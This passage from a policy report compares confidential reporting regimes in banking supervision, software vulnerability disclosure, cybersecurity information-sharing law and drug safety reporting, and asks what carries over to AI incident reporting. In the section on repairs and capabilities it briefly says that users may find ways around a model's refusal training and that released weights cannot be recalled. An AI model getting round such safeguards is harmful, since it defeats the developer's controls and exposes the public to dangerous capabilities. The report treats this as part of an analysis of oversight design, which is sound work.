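It is less clear that publishing the ratings and findings would have led to a better outcome. SVB's liquidity rating was "strong" until August 2022 and "satisfactory" after that, with all six liquidity findings still open. The ratings alone would have reassured depositors. The findings would have been more alarming. They might have led some depositors to leave in late 2021, before rising interest rates had caused most of the bond losses, or they might have started the same run earlier. Investors could already see the bond losses in SVB's published accounts, and most did little about them for months.

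People still disagree about why the supervisors were slow. The 2023 review partly blamed a policy shift after 2018, which cut requirements for mid-sized banks and, staff said, raised the burden of proof for criticising one. In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, presented the first results of an outside review by the consulting firm Starling. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Liezel Once, 2026) reports that the Starling review found staff knew or should have known of the weaknesses by March 2022. The review did not blame the 2018 changes. It blamed a long-standing culture of risk aversion, in which examiners felt safer doing nothing than acting wrongly. *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (Times of Oman, 2026) adds that unclear authority over decisions made this worse.

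Senator Elizabeth Warren called the new review an attempt to rewrite history. A letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in June had already questioned Starling's ties to Randal Quarles, who led supervision when the Federal Reserve relaxed the rules. The Federal Reserve has not released Starling's full report, so outsiders will find the dispute hard to settle. But the two reviews agree that the supervisors had the information and were slow to use it, which is the point that matters most for a reporting channel.

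The Federal Reserve now requires examination teams to send its supervision leaders a monthly report of any matter where they were unsure whether to act. In a July 2026 speech, *Modernizing financial regulation*, Bowman noted that SVB had dozens of outstanding matters when it failed and concluded that "more findings do not equal better supervision". The list of 31 findings partly supports this, since the few that mattered most were among many about passwords, vendors and data, but the six on liquidity were not hard to spot.

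One failure can't show that secret supervision generally works badly. The public sees failures but rarely successes, because the records stay secret when a bank quietly fixes a problem.

### Suspicious activity reports

Banks also report on their customers, through a channel with much stronger protection. When a bank suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves money laundering or another crime, it must file a suspicious activity report, normally within 30 days, with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

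The law protects the bank and its staff from being sued by the customer over the report, and forbids them to tell the customer that it exists. The Federal Reserve has an ordinary procedure for releasing supervisory information, but its rules bar it from authorising the release of these reports for use in a private lawsuit, however much a litigant needs them.

Banks face heavy penalties for failing to report. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures in its anti-money-laundering controls, which included not reporting suspicious transactions. The safe harbour protects banks from lawsuits over what they report, so it did not cover TD Bank's omissions.

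A bank that has immunity for reporting and faces large fines for silence should report almost anything. If a report costs $200 to prepare and a missed case of laundering costs $2 million in fines, the bank saves money on average by reporting any transaction with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of being criminal. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models the result. In the model, the bank knows more than the government about which transactions look bad, and the government uses the reports to choose what to investigate. Raising the fine at first makes the bank more careful. Beyond a certain point, the bank protects itself by reporting transactions it barely suspects. The government can then no longer tell which reports to take seriously, and if the bank reports everything, its reports carry no information.

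Takáts found American data that fit this account. As penalties rose, banks filed more reports, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. Other things changed over the same years, so this evidence is only suggestive. He proposed lower fines and a small fee for each report, to discourage banks from filing weak ones.

FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 large banks and found that at the median bank, investigators followed up on about 4% of its reports. Banks want to file fewer reports, so they have a reason to publicise that figure, and it leaves out reports that investigators find useful years later when they search the database. Still, FinCEN and the banking agencies accepted part of the banks' complaint in October 2025, when they told banks that they don't have to record their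 reasons each time they decide against filing.

### Changes to the rules in 2026

US agencies are loosening the secrecy rules for banks. The FDIC proposed changes in June 2026, and the OCC followed in August. Arnold & Porter's *FDIC Proposes Substantial Overhaul of Confidential Information Regulations* (2026) describes the FDIC proposal as the first major update to the agency's rules in about three decades. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) explains that both proposals would generally let banks share supervisory information with affiliates, service providers and possible merger partners without asking permission each time. The Federal Reserve had already stopped requiring approval for sharing with service providers in 2020.

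The OCC would go further by letting trade associations receive anonymised supervisory information for use in advocacy and by removing the rule's references to unauthorised disclosure as a possible crime, according to Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References*. Heightened secrecy would also end after 25 years, the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports. That would help historians, but the information would come too late to help current depositors.

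The agencies are also more worried about leaks from their own computers. In July 2026 they said they would limit how much highly sensitive bank data they send and store, and would sometimes read it at the bank instead (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). They have promised to tell affected banks within 72 hours of discovering a breach that exposes supervisory information, unless the law prevents them.

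In August the OCC and FDIC also adopted final rules that direct examiners towards material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The rules may prevent another list of 31 findings in which the important ones are hard to see. But examiners could also write down less about weak management, which was the subject of the most urgent findings at SVB in 2022.

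### What carries over to AI

The non-waiver rule would be the easiest part to copy. With an equivalent of 1828(x), an AI developer could show an agency its lawyer's analysis of a dangerous finding without making it available to future plaintiffs. The public would lose little, because without the rule the developer would probably keep the analysis to itself. Having agency staff read documents on site would also transfer well, since an agency can't leak attack code that it never copied.

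The argument that secrecy prevents bank runs applies poorly to AI developers, which have no depositors who could ruin them within hours by withdrawing their money. Developers have reason to keep information secret because attackers or rivals could use it, but that justifies withholding the technical details, not the fact that a safeguard failed.

Secrecy would also hide more in AI than it does in banking. Banks publish audited accounts, so supervisors' files mostly assess figures that investors can already see. An unreleased AI model may have no public figures, and a confidential report could be the only account of a test that exists outside the company.

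Banking supervision differs from AI reporting most in the access it gives officials. AI reporting laws mostly rely on the company to describe its own incident or assessment. A bank examiner who doubts what a manager says about liquidity can ask for the model behind the forecast, test it against the bank's records and question the person who built it. This takes a lot of people. At the end of 2022, the Federal Reserve had 15 full-time staff on Silicon Valley Bank alone, fewer than the 20 it had approved. An AI agency with the same powers would need engineers who could rerun a developer's tests on the developer's own computers, and officials willing to act on the results before being certain.

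## What does the sharing of software flaws show?

Software makers fix most of the serious flaws that outsiders report to them, even though these outsiders, unlike bank examiners, usually can't demand to see a company's records. They usually report flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then tells the public after it is fixed or a deadline passes.

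### One flaw from discovery to publication

The invented AI developer, whose model found a flaw in the control software of several hundred water utilities, is a finder in this sense, and the company that wrote the software is the maker. On day 0 the developer sends the maker a description of the flaw, a list of affected versions, enough code to reproduce the attack, and the date on which it will publish. It chooses a date 90 days away. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, also gives makers 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

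Suppose the maker doesn't answer, and after two weeks the developer asks a coordinator for help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between finders and makers. It normally publishes 45 days after first contacting a maker, but in this example it agrees to keep to the developer's date. A coordinator is most useful when several makers have used the same faulty code. If one of them announces its repair early, attackers learn about the flaw while the other makers' customers are still exposed.

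The maker confirms the flaw on day 25 and releases a repair on day 80. Utilities need time to install it, because they can't restart their pumps whenever they like. To allow for this, Project Zero withholds the technical details for another 30 days when a repair arrives on time. The developer does the same and publishes them on day 110. Other makers can then check their own code for the same mistake.

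The deadline matters most when the maker would rather do nothing. Suppose repairing and announcing the flaw would cost the maker $2 million, and an attack through it would cost $10 million. If there is a one-in-ten chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently, doing nothing costs $1 million on average, so the maker leaves the flaw alone. Once the finder sets a date for publishing the flaw, the maker has to expect attackers to read about it before it is repaired. If that raises the chance of an attack to nine in ten, doing nothing costs $9 million on average, so the maker pays for the repair.

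Public disclosure, or the prospect of it, does seem to push software makers to fix flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) found that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Google's Project Zero said in 2020 that makers had fixed 97.7% of the flaws it reported under its 90-day disclosure policy. That figure is probably close to the best a deadline can achieve, because a small maker might ignore a less famous finder.

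The threat to publish a flaw works because the finder is an outsider who doesn't need the maker's consent. When an AI developer discovers a dangerous capability in its own unreleased model, the finder and the maker are the same company. Unless an employee or an outside tester also knows, nobody can set a deadline for publication.

### What the 2015 act protects

Companies also share information about attacks and flaws with the government and with each other. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives them legal protection when they share "cyber threat indicators". These include the internet addresses that attackers use, software vulnerabilities and methods of exploiting them, according to *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG). The water-utility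 flaw would probably qualify.

The text of the act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, contains four main protections:

- Courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private company for sharing an indicator in the way the act prescribes.
- Competitors may exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law, as long as they don't also discuss prices, customers or future plans.
- Agencies must withhold the indicators from anyone who requests them under freedom-of-information law, and have no discretion to release them.
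- Federal, state and local regulators may not use an indicator to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, though it may inform new rules on cybersecurity.

The act also contains a non-waiver rule like the one for banks, which protects trade secrets as well as legal privilege.

These protections have significant limits. Immunity covers only the act of sharing, so customers can still sue over the security failure that let the attackers in. To qualify for immunity, a company that emails an indicator to the government generally has to send it through the Department of Homeland Security, unless it is writing to its own regulator about a threat. The president may choose another agency to receive indicators as well, but not the Defense Department or its National Security Agency (NSA). The non-waiver rule covers only indicators and defensive measures. The invented developer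 could safely send in the flaw, but the rule would not cover its lawyer's memo about who might sue over it.

It is less clear how the act applies to findings about AI models themselves. Michael Daniel heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs. He would still like Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. A company might want to be more certain that the act covers an embarrassing finding before sending it.

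### The lapse of the act

Congress wrote the act to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Six weeks later, lawmakers revived it until 30 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*). It lapsed again for a few days before a funding law of 3 February extended it to 30 September 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*). A stopgap bill then moved the date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

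In early December 2026, the act is therefore due to expire in less than a week unless Congress extends it again. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, while the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any long renewal to limit how officials may press social media companies about what people post. His objection has little to do with threat indicators, but for over a year it has limited the act's protections to short extensions.

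The lapses are a small natural test of whether the protections matter. The Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, warned in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) that without the protections companies might be less willing to share, and the market for some security services might collapse. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

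That is one person's impression of a short gap in the protections. Companies that already had sharing agreements could reasonably expect Congress to renew the act, and one Senate bill would have made the protections retroactive. Still, it suggests that protection matters more to companies deciding whether to join a sharing scheme than to those that have shared for years. Most frontier developers would be deciding whether to join.

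### Many protections and few returns

Automated Indicator Sharing, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched in 2016 to carry out the act, has a longer record. Participants connect a server to the system and can send and receive indicators automatically, at no charge. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives the yearly figures.

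| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The legal protections were the same throughout these years, so they can't explain the swings. Much of the fall in 2022 happened because one federal agency, which had been sharing about 9 million indicators, stopped sharing them. Most of the recovery in 2024 came from one cybersecurity company, which joined that March and added over 4 million indicators to each of two collections. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been below 2.3 million.

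Participants had reasons to lose interest. The inspector general's office interviewed eight of them for *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022), and they generally said the information was not consistently useful. Most indicators came without enough context to act on. For example, a utility might receive an internet address with no explanation of why it was dangerous or whether attackers still used it. Some of the addresses and files were harmless, so a participant that blocked everything on the list could cut off legitimate traffic. CISA could not confirm how many indicators it had shared, because its staff had no direct access to the databases.

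The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues* quotes the inspector general's finding that CISA also had no strategy for recruiting and retaining the organisations that supplied data. The agency had lost staff too, including two contractors in 2021 when their funding ran out.

Participants in the latest review were more positive, and said that the system helped to protect them. But the inspector general had asked 135 organisations for their views and only ten replied, none of them federal agencies. Those that replied probably value the system more than those that did not.

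In the terms of the earlier model, the act lowers R, what a company loses by reporting, but sets F, what it loses if caught hiding something, at zero. Under the U.S. Code, the act creates no duty to share and no liability for staying out. A company therefore shares only if the benefit outweighs the small burden that remains, such as an engineer's time. The act makes that less likely because it bars the government from withholding indicators from companies that never send any. A company can use the whole feed without contributing, and the inspector general's 2020 review found that few participants shared indicators. Kolt and colleagues would avoid this problem among AI developers by allowing only contributors to receive reports.

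The record makes it hard to believe that legal risk is the main thing holding companies back. Even after the law had removed much of that risk, many companies left a system that gave them little they could use. The protections may still have helped, since participation nearly tripled between 2016 and 2020 and perhaps would not have done so without them. The table also counts only one system, and companies share through industry groups as well.

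### When reporting becomes a duty

In 2022 Congress decided that the government was not learning enough about attacks on essential services through voluntary sharing. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require companies in sectors such as energy and water to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

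Companies don't have to do this yet because the duty depends on a rule that CISA has not issued. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline to finish it. In July 2026 SC Media (*CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*) reported that the agency expected to finish by September. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there in November. Many commenters on the proposal wanted a narrower scope and less paperwork. Four years after the law passed, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

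CIRCIA combines a duty to report with many of the 2015 act's protections. It exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests, restricts their use in regulatory action, and keeps them out of evidence in court, along with drafts that a company wrote solely to prepare them. A company that fails to report may receive a subpoena, and CISA can pass what it learns that way to regulators and prosecutors. Unlike the 2015 act, CIRCIA therefore both reduces the legal risk of reporting and increases the legal risk of not reporting.

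Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required the makers of products, rather than the organisations attacked, to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident affecting the products' security. A maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available for a vulnerability, or a month after the fuller notification for an incident. Fines for failing to report can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

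The maker files its report through a single online platform, which sends it simultaneously to a national computer emergency team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally forwards the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, but may delay this for security reasons.

When the law was still a draft, about fifty security specialists warned in an open letter that it would give many governments a running list of unrepaired flaws. Thieves would want the list, and the governments' own intelligence services might too. The final law addresses the risk of theft better than the risk of espionage. It allows delays and partial reports in sensitive cases, but it contains no general ban on using a reported flaw to spy.

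The European duty also doesn't cover flaws that nobody has exploited yet. A maker that repaired the water-utility flaw before anyone exploited it would not have to report it. That is sensible for software, since the repair removes most of the danger, but an AI reporting duty that applied only after exploitation would leave the same gap as California's.

### What a state can do with a secret flaw

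A government that knows about an unrepaired software flaw can tell the maker, or it can keep quiet and use the flaw to break into the computers of foreign governments and criminals. According to the Washington Post, the NSA kept quiet about a flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it for more than five years. The NSA told Microsoft in early 2017, after losing control of the tool it used to exploit the flaw, and Microsoft released a repair in March. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, attackers built it into WannaCry, malicious software that locked over 200,000 computers and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. The US government later blamed North Korea.

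The US government decides such cases through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a board of officials from intelligence, law enforcement, defence and civilian departments. They weigh how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and how valuable it is for spying or police work. If they keep the flaw secret, they review the decision each year. The NSA, one of the agencies with most to gain from keeping flaws secret, runs the board's secretariat.

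In a document released after pressure from Senator Ron Wyden, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which it had withheld in earlier years. It did not say how many it was still withholding, so outsiders can't work out what share it discloses.

If a company reports a flaw under the 2015 act, the law is unclear on whether agencies may use it for foreign espionage. The act lists the purposes for which agencies may use an indicator, and foreign espionage is not among them. But a later clause provides that nothing in the act affects "authorized law enforcement or intelligence activities". A company cannot check how agencies reconcile the two clauses.

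China gives makers less choice about whom they tell. Since September 2021, its rules have required makers of network products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it, usually long before a fix exists. The rules also forbid sharing details of an unpublished flaw with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

Three months later, in a well-known case, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a vast number of programs. The engineer told the American foundation that maintains it, which is ordinary coordinated disclosure. Chinese media then reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with the division for six months because the division had not told it promptly.

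There are three main pieces of evidence that flaws reported in China reach its security services. In 2017 the threat intelligence firm Recorded Future found that China's national vulnerability database, which the Ministry of State Security runs, tended to publish the most dangerous flaws late. Recorded Future later found that the database had backdated at least 267 of those entries. Cary and Del Rosso's *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, found that under the 2021 rules the industry ministry passes reports to a national response centre whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security. In its 2022 *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft noted that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and judged that the increase probably reflected the first full year of the rules.

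This is good evidence that the security services have access to the reports, but weaker evidence of what they do with them. None of the three traced a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack. The delays that Recorded Future found came before the 2021 rules, and Microsoft's increase could have other causes, such as better detection or more skilled hackers. Even without proof, a Western company has a reason to send as little detail as the rules allow if it thinks a ministry might pass the flaw to spies before the repair is ready.

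### Repairs and capabilities

In coordinated disclosure, the details of a software flaw stay secret while its maker works on a repair. The deadline for publishing them can be based on how long the repair should take. Once most users have installed the repair, the secrecy can end, because publishing the details then helps defenders more than attackers.

Some findings about AI fit this pattern. When a model finds a flaw in water-utility software, the software's maker can repair it in the usual way. The weaknesses in older cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 are a harder case, because fixing them means replacing systems all over the world, which takes years.

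After a software maker repairs a flaw that a model found, the model can still look for others. The model's developer can refuse to release it, restrict who uses it or train it to decline certain requests, but users may find ways around that training. If the developer has already published the model's weights, it can't recall the copies. A rival's next model may have the same ability even if the first developer acts responsibly. And if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, there may be no product to repair, because the weakness is in the human body.

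A 90-day deadline would therefore put pressure on an AI developer only where the developer could do something useful in that time, such as strengthening a safeguard. If nobody can remove a capability, publishing the details on day 90 could be as dangerous as publishing them on day 1. The government and the developer would then have a good reason to keep the details secret for years. Outsiders would not get the kind of full account that normally follows a software repair and lets them judge whether the maker acted quickly enough.

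## What have drug companies told regulators, and what have they held back?

Drug companies send regulators two main kinds of safety evidence: results from the trials they run before a drug goes on sale, and reports of harm from people who take it afterwards. Much of this evidence has become public through databases, information requests and lawsuits, so researchers can compare what companies told the government with what they told doctors. Nobody can yet make a similar comparison for AI developers.

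### From a patient to a warning label

Pharmacovigilance means collecting and assessing reports of harm from medicines already on sale. Suppose a man's liver fails three weeks after he starts a new arthritis drug. His doctor suspects the drug and can tell either the manufacturer or the regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most American reports go first to the manufacturer, which then has to work out how soon it must pass them on to the FDA.

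The eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires a drug company to report any adverse event that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of first hearing about it, wherever in the world it happened. The company must then investigate and send what it finds. An event is serious if it causes death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if a patient needs treatment to prevent one of these. It is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or less specific version. For example, liver failure is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes.

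*Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of five regulators, found that they agreed most closely on the 15-day deadline. China also wants preliminary notice within 24 hours of any death that a medicine may have caused.

The American rule covers events "whether or not considered drug related", so a manufacturer must normally report an event even if it blames something else. But if the event occurred in a study run after approval, the company must report it within 15 days only if it sees a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. Less urgent cases go into periodic reports, which are due every three months for the first three years after approval and once a year after that. Each report includes the company's analysis and a list of what it has done about side effects.

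The company gets little legal protection in return. It may deny that a report is an admission that its drug caused harm, but this is not a blanket defence (Minsk 2013, *Adverse Event Reporting for Pharmaceutical Products*), and the patient can still sue.

Regulators then look for signals, patterns that suggest a new risk. One common method compares proportions. Suppose 20 of the FDA's 500 reports about the arthritis drug (4%) involve liver failure, compared with 5,000 of its million reports about other drugs (0.5%). Liver failure is then eight times as common in reports about the arthritis drug. A widely used rule of thumb is to investigate when this ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test suggests the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

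The ratio can stay the same even when many events go unreported. If doctors fail to report half the events of each kind, it is still 8. It is much more sensitive to selective disclosure, in which someone reports part of what they know and withholds the rest because of its likely effect on the reader. If the manufacturer hides 15 of the 20 liver cases and reports everything else, the ratio falls to about 2, and the FDA might not investigate.

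The FDA publishes a list of possible signals of serious drug risks every quarter. According to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, a drug's appearance on the list means only that the agency is looking into it. The agency may then decide no action is necessary, ask for more data, change the label, restrict how doctors use the drug, or suspend or withdraw it.

### What the public can look up

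In March 2026 the FDA began moving to a single system from seven databases that together took in about 6 million reports a year. Anyone can search the new system, and reports appear as they come in instead of once a quarter. The agency also publishes raw data files, but readers have to file a freedom-of-information request to get an individual case report.

The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), publishes a profile of each medicine that lists every suspected reaction reported to it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs a public website with combined figures for each drug. EMA's *Access to EudraVigilance data* explains that levels of access vary by group. Companies, for example, can see more detail about cases involving their own products.

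All three regulators keep patients' identities secret. The doctor's written account of what happened is also generally missing from the public databases, although it is often the best evidence about the cause.

The FDA also warns that its public reports are unverified, often duplicated, and can't be used to work out how common a side effect is. The MHRA says its profiles can't be used for that either, because it doesn't know how many people took a drug without any trouble. These databases are still far more open than the channels for bank examinations or AI incidents. Publishing a side effect doesn't help anyone cause harm, so there is no such risk to justify secrecy.

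### Missing and late reports

Most side effects never reach a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study had searched intensively for drug reactions, for example in a hospital's records, so its count could be compared with the number reported to the official system. In the median study, 94% of reactions had not been reported. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%. A Canadian study described in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* found that only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a condition in which the skin dies and peels off, had been reported to the national monitoring programme.

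These figures mostly describe doctors and other health workers, who seem to have fairly ordinary reasons for staying silent. *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* describes a survey of American physicians in which 67% said they would probably report an event to the FDA. The most common reasons for not reporting were not knowing how (68%), not having time (68%) and not knowing that they should (55%), none of which better legal protection would solve.

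Drug manufacturers know they have to report serious, unexpected adverse events to the FDA, but some of their reports arrive late. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic studied more than 1.6 million such reports that the FDA received between January 2004 and June 2014. About 10% missed the 15-day deadline, including 40,464 that involved a death (Medical Xpress, *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA*, 2015). Almost 40,000 took more than six months (Andrews, *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*, 2015). Reports involving a death were late more often than the others, at about 12% compared with about 9%.

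The gap between fatal and other cases could mean that companies hold back reports of deaths. The researchers say companies may also spend longer checking these reports, although the rule gives them no extra time. The true delays could be longer, because the study relied on the dates companies gave for first hearing of an event. The FDA has sent companies warning letters about incorrect dates and about classifying serious events as minor ones.

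A newer study of medical devices casts some doubt on the idea that companies delay the worst cases. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes 4.4 million reports by manufacturers from September 2019 to the end of 2022, all due within 30 days. About 71% arrived on time, 14% were late, and the rest had missing or invalid dates. About 7% of reports involving deaths were late, compared with 14% of those involving malfunctions, the reverse of the pattern for drugs. More than half of the late reports came from three manufacturers. Poor record-keeping at a few companies could therefore explain much of the delay, although some companies may also have delayed on purpose.

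Weak enforcement probably contributes to late reporting. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*, the editor of the journal that published the drug study noted at the time that no company had been disciplined for reporting late. The main sanction in the reporting rule is that the FDA may withdraw its approval of the drug. That would cost the company a great deal, but it would also deprive patients of a medicine they need, so a company that sends some reports late can reasonably expect the FDA not to do it.

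### The antidepressant trials

The best measurement of what a regulator knew and the public didn't comes from antidepressant trials. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's internal reviews of 12 antidepressants it approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers searched for a published article on every trial and wrote to the manufacturer when they couldn't find one.

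| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive, against the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read every published article would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%. The 11 articles in the fourth column each highlighted a favourable result instead of the one the trial was designed to measure. Nine left out the main result, and the other two gave it less prominence.

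The journals also made the drugs look more effective than they were. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's advantage over placebo in standard deviations, a unit based on how much patients' scores vary. The average advantage was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so publication inflated it by about a third. The journals overstated the benefit of all 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%.

The drugs still did better than placebo in the FDA's full data, so this doesn't show that they were useless. The study also could not establish whether companies had decided not to submit articles about failed trials or journals had rejected them.

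The FDA had the unfavourable results because companies couldn't choose which trials to tell it about. A company that wants to use a trial to support an application for approval must register it with the agency and specify in advance how it will measure success. It must later hand over the results, including raw data, which the FDA's own statisticians analyse. So the agency knows a trial exists before anyone knows the results. This solves the problem in Dye's model of disclosure, where an outsider can't tell a company with bad news from one with no news. It also helps that the company can't sell the drug without the FDA's approval.

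The agency did much less to correct the journals. Turner's team found the reviews of the four newer drugs on the FDA's website, but for the eight older ones they relied on copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, another analysis of FDA files, found that the material the agency released under such requests lacked patients' average improvement for nine trials, none of which had shown a significant benefit.

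Reporting has improved since then. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update with the same title, examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%, compared with 11% of negative trials for the older drugs). Five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone, and two of the four drugs had no unpublished trials.

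### Rofecoxib

Drug companies reported the antidepressant trials to the regulator but not to the public. With rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx from 1999, Merck gave even the regulator incomplete information.

In 2000 *The New England Journal of Medicine* published a large Merck trial that compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller. The article counted 17 heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib and four in the other group. It left out three more in the rofecoxib group because they happened after a cut-off date. Merck had given the FDA the full count before the article appeared, and the agency published it a few months later, but doctors who relied on the journal wouldn't have seen it. The journal's editors learned from lawsuit documents that some of the authors had known about the extra heart attacks in time to include them, and published an expression of concern in December 2005.

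The FDA's information about deaths was less complete. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) used court documents to reconstruct two trials of rofecoxib in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. In April 2001, Merck's own analysis, which counted deaths among everyone assigned to each treatment, showed about three times as many with rofecoxib as with placebo. The safety report Merck sent to the FDA in July counted only deaths during treatment or shortly afterwards, and showed less than twice as many. The FDA knew that more patients had died on rofecoxib and asked about it that December, but it didn't have the analysis that showed the difference most clearly. Merck disputed this account and said it had given the agency the mortality data.

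Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after another trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers* lists rofecoxib among products whose makers, it says, hid evidence of harm from the FDA. It also states that the makers of rofecoxib and three other drugs paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to tell the agency and doctors about serious reactions. But Merck pleaded guilty only to promoting rofecoxib for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. The company settled a civil case over claims that it had made misleading statements about the drug's heart safety.

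### Study 329

Study 329 tested the antidepressant paroxetine on 275 adolescents with depression. SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), sold the drug as Paxil. The article on the study, published in 2001, presented paroxetine as safe and effective for this age group. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a medical communications company wrote the article, and SmithKline Beecham sent it to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to adolescents, a use that regulators had not approved.

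The FDA received the results in 2002, when GSK applied for changes to the drug's label. It judged that the trial had failed to show a benefit, but it didn't have a clear count of suicidal behaviour. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes how some antidepressant trials recorded suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts under headings such as "emotional lability", hospital admission or treatment failure, where an official reading a summary table could easily miss them. In May 2003 GSK gave the MHRA, the British regulator, a new analysis of its trials in children and adolescents that showed more suicidal behaviour with paroxetine than with placebo. Within weeks the MHRA advised doctors not to prescribe the drug to depressed patients under 18.

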